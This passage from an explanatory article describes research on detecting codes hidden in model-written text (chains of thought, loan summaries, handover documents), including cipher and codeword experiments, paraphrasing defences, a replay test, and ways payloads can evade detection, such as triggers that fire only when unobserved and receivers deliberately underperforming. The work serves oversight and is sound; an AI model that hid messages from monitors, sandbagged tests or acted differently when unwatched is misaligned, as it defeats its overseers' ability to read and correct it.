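Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had created. Most of the texts were chains of thought, so the model that wrote a text was also its receiver. In one experiment, they trained three copies of a small Qwen model to follow a coin through a series of flips and say which side it ended on. One copy reasoned in plain words. Another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails.

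The researchers then had the copies read one another's reasoning and answer immediately. Guessing was right about half the time, so reading the text could raise a copy's accuracy by at most about 50 percentage points.

| Codewords the receiver knows | Codewords the checker knows | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 0.92 |
| Two | None | 0.70 |
| Four | Two | 0.29 |
| None | None | 0.01 |

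In two of these pairs the checker was missing two codewords, but the gap was 0.70 in one and 0.29 in the other. A checker that has "Sun" and "Moon" can probably infer what "East" and "West" mean in the same place. The number of missing codewords would therefore have been a poor predictor of how well the code worked.

A person might guess the meaning of "Sun" and "Moon" quickly, so the large gaps partly reflect the use of small models that had no time to reason. In a further test, the researchers made two Qwen models reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" to their reasoning. As the models reasoned for longer, they worked out the codewords more often and the gap shrank. A researcher who finds a gap should therefore let the checker reason for longer before concluding that it can't read the text.

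The researchers also trained a paraphraser to close the gap. They rewarded it when its version helped the receiver and the checker equally. They penalized it when the receiver's answers got worse, because otherwise it could have closed the gap by deleting everything useful.

Before paraphrasing, the receiver gained 51 points from the four-codeword texts and the checker gained 3.5. After paraphrasing, the receiver still gained 51 points but the checker gained 48, so the normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. A paraphraser trained without the reward for closing the gap only reduced it to 0.91. The successful paraphraser had learned to put the code into words that the checker could use. However, training it required a receiver that knew the code, and a user with a suspicious handover document doesn't have one.

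### Checkers from the receiver's own family

Another experiment suggests that related models may be better at reading each other's codes. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a visible cipher that replaced pairs of letters. The reasoning was about a program with a deliberate flaw that only one input would trigger, and each reader had to find that input.

After training on 5,000 examples, the fine-tuned model found the input in 87 percent of cases. Ordinary GPT-4.1 found it in 80 percent and GPT-4.1-mini in 71 percent, although neither had learned the cipher. GPT-5-mini found it in 41 percent and GPT-5 in 30 percent. The normalised gap was 0.10 with GPT-4.1 as the checker and 0.65 with GPT-5.

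The older models may have done better because they belong to the receiver's family and have similar habits. But GPT-5 often returned an empty answer when given the cipher, perhaps because its safety training discouraged it from handling disguised text. An empty answer counted as a failure to decode, so the experiment can't separate inability from refusal. Astra's success with Fable's pictures also suggests that a model from another company may be able to read a code.

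The same experiment shows how the normalised gap can mislead. With 6,000 training examples, the normalised gap for GPT-5 reached its maximum of 1.0 because GPT-5 never found the input. But the fine-tuned model found it only 24 percent of the time, and the gap in percentage points had fallen from 56 to 24.

### Codes in loan summaries

The texts most like a handover document were summaries of loan applications. A Qwen model wrote the summary in one run and decided whether to grant the loan in another, using only the summary. The researchers made the correct decision depend on the applicant's nationality, which the model wasn't allowed to mention in the summary. The financial facts alone led to the right decision about 70 percent of the time.

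The researchers taught the model six ways to hide the nationality, such as using "job" for one group and "employment" for the other. The trained receiver then made the right decision every time, while a checker that hadn't learned the codes was right 48 to 74 percent of the time. The gap ranged from 27 to 52 points across the six codes. Two of the codes relied on the summary's ideas, and they survived even an aggressive paraphrase.

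The two largest gaps had different causes. On summaries that used capital letters in headings as a code, the checker was right only 48 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent on ordinary summaries. The coded summaries were longer and more cautious than the ones it had trained on, and the checker tended to approve every loan. When the researchers asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, it was right 65 percent of the time, so much of the gap had come from the unfamiliar style.

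Rewriting didn't help with the other code, which added invented concerns about matters such as credit history. These concerns misled the checker, but the receiver had learned to ignore them. A hidden code can therefore give the receiver an advantage by showing it which parts of the visible text to ignore.

### Applying the method to a pasted prompt

None of these experiments used a prompt that a person had carried between sessions. Anwar and colleagues say the method extends easily to a separate sender and receiver, but it requires three things that a relay doesn't always provide.

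The researcher must give the same text to different readers. This is easy when a user has carried the text between sessions, since they have the document and can paste it into as many sessions as they like. Reproducing the original receiving session can be harder if the company has since updated the model, or if that session had memories or project files that a fresh one lacks.

Researchers must also be able to observe the response without causing harm. If the second session only gives advice or writes code, they can examine the answer before anyone uses it. For the budgeting tool, they could use a copy of the project with invented transactions. Testing a session that can move real money would require a realistic imitation of the bank, and the model might notice that it was fake.

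The effect of the message also has to appear during the test. This is the condition a relay is most likely to fail, because a handover document can influence weeks of work, whereas a chain of thought has usually had its effect once the model answers.

Choosing the readers is a further problem. The experimenters knew which model could read the code because they had trained it. Nobody knows whether an ordinary handover document contains a code, or which readers can decode it. A fresh session of the model that wrote the document would be a sensible receiver, and another company's model could serve as the checker. But the two may differ in ability, which can produce a gap between their results even if the document contains no code.

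A difference in ability between readers can also mask the effect of a hidden message. In one test with school mathematics problems, readable reasoning raised a small checker's score by 78 points and the larger receiver's by 59. The checker had more to gain because it solved 15 percent of the problems unaided, compared with 32 percent for the receiver. This 19-point difference in gains could have masked a modest advantage that the receiver got from a hidden message.

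### A replay test for a handover document

A researcher could reduce this problem by testing a reworded version of the document as well. They would give the original and the reworded version to fresh sessions of the model that wrote it, then do the same with another model. The results might look like this, with invented figures for how often each model completes the next task:

| Reader | Original document | Reworded document | Loss from rewording |
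|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote it | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Another model | 60% | 56% | 4 points |

Rewording costs the writer's own model 16 points more than it costs the other model. If s is the success rate, the quantity to measure is

D = [s(same, original) − s(same, reworded)] − [s(other, original) − s(other, reworded)].

This compares each model with itself, so it matters less if one model is better overall. If the paraphraser drops an ordinary detail that both models need, both should do worse. A large D suggests that the original wording contained something only the writer's own model could use.

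Models give different answers when they repeat a task, so a researcher would learn little from one session of each kind. With n independent runs in each of the four cells, the standard error of D is at most 1/√n. With a hundred runs per cell, the error could be as large as 10 points, and a D of 16 points could easily be due to chance. Four hundred runs per cell would reduce the maximum error to 5 points but require 1,600 sessions. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of only 5 points, the researcher would need about 3,000 runs per cell. A company could automate this, but a user with a few chat windows could at best notice a very large effect.

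The researcher should decide what to measure before looking at the results, because some differences will appear by chance if they compare enough kinds of behaviour. They could measure task success, or how often a session does something not requested in the document, such as sending the user's data to an outside address.

Several rewordings would guard against one bad paraphrase. The writer's own model may also work better with prompts in its own style, much as the loan checker did. To test for this, a fresh session of that model could write one of the rewordings, which would keep the style but change many of the individual wording choices. That session might also preserve a code it recognised, so its version should not be the only rewording.

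Planting a known message in a few documents would also help check the test. If the test misses those messages, a result of zero on the suspicious document is weak evidence that it carries no message. Even a test that finds planted messages can miss a payload that survives rewording, the same weakness that Anwar and colleagues criticise in Anthropic's paraphrasing test. The researcher should therefore also compare how well each model performs with the original document and with no document.

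### Messages that the test misses

A payload can be useless until the receiver has some other piece of information. Suppose the next session must choose between settings 0 and 1, and a file in the project also contains a 0 or a 1. The hidden bit encodes only whether the right setting matches the number in the file. A session with the file can work out the setting by combining the two. If a test session lacks the file, decoding the bit doesn't help it choose, because both settings are still equally likely.

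Anwar and colleagues prove that a payload of this kind can produce a gap of exactly zero in one setting and a positive gap once the missing information is available. Giving the test sessions the same files and tools as the real one removes this problem, unless the message depends on an event that hasn't happened yet. For example, it might take effect only when the budgeting tool gains access to a bank account, or when the model concludes that nobody is testing it. Researchers can simulate the events they think of, but not every possible trigger.

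The test can also measure the wrong task. In one experiment, researchers encoded every word of some mathematics reasoning but left the numbers alone. The checker could still find the answers, and the gap was less than one point. When the task was instead to detect whether similarly encoded reasoning contained a planted remark about being evaluated, the gap was 45 points. A researcher who tests only whether a handover document helps the next session fix bugs may miss a message about something else.

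No finite list of tasks can rule out every payload, because a message can always concern something that isn't on the list. But a longer list leaves the sender fewer options. To go undetected, the payload must not affect the result of any task, which is difficult if the tasks cover the actions the user most wants to prevent.

A receiver that recognised the test could also hide its advantage by doing badly on purpose. It would have to do about as badly as the checker, since ignoring the document completely would look strange. Using several checkers, without identifying them to the receiver, would make this harder.

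Finally, there may be no gap because every model can read the code. In another loan experiment, the researchers trained a Qwen model to describe English applicants negatively and Welsh applicants positively, without naming their nationality. The model then predicted the decisions from the tone of its summaries with 88 percent accuracy. The original model, without this training, did equally well from the same summaries.

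In such a case, asking models about the text is more useful than comparing what they do with it. Any capable model can say which decision the tone of a loan summary favours, if asked. The wording of the question still matters, because neither model could identify the applicant's nationality from the summary. A user with a handover document could ask several models what it encourages the next session to do, and which of those things it never states openly.

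A public code may also become private later. Anwar and colleagues note that in an earlier study of the same kind of loan task, the model began with a code based on tone but switched, after much more training, to one that the untrained model couldn't use. A company that relies on this test would need to repeat it as training continues.
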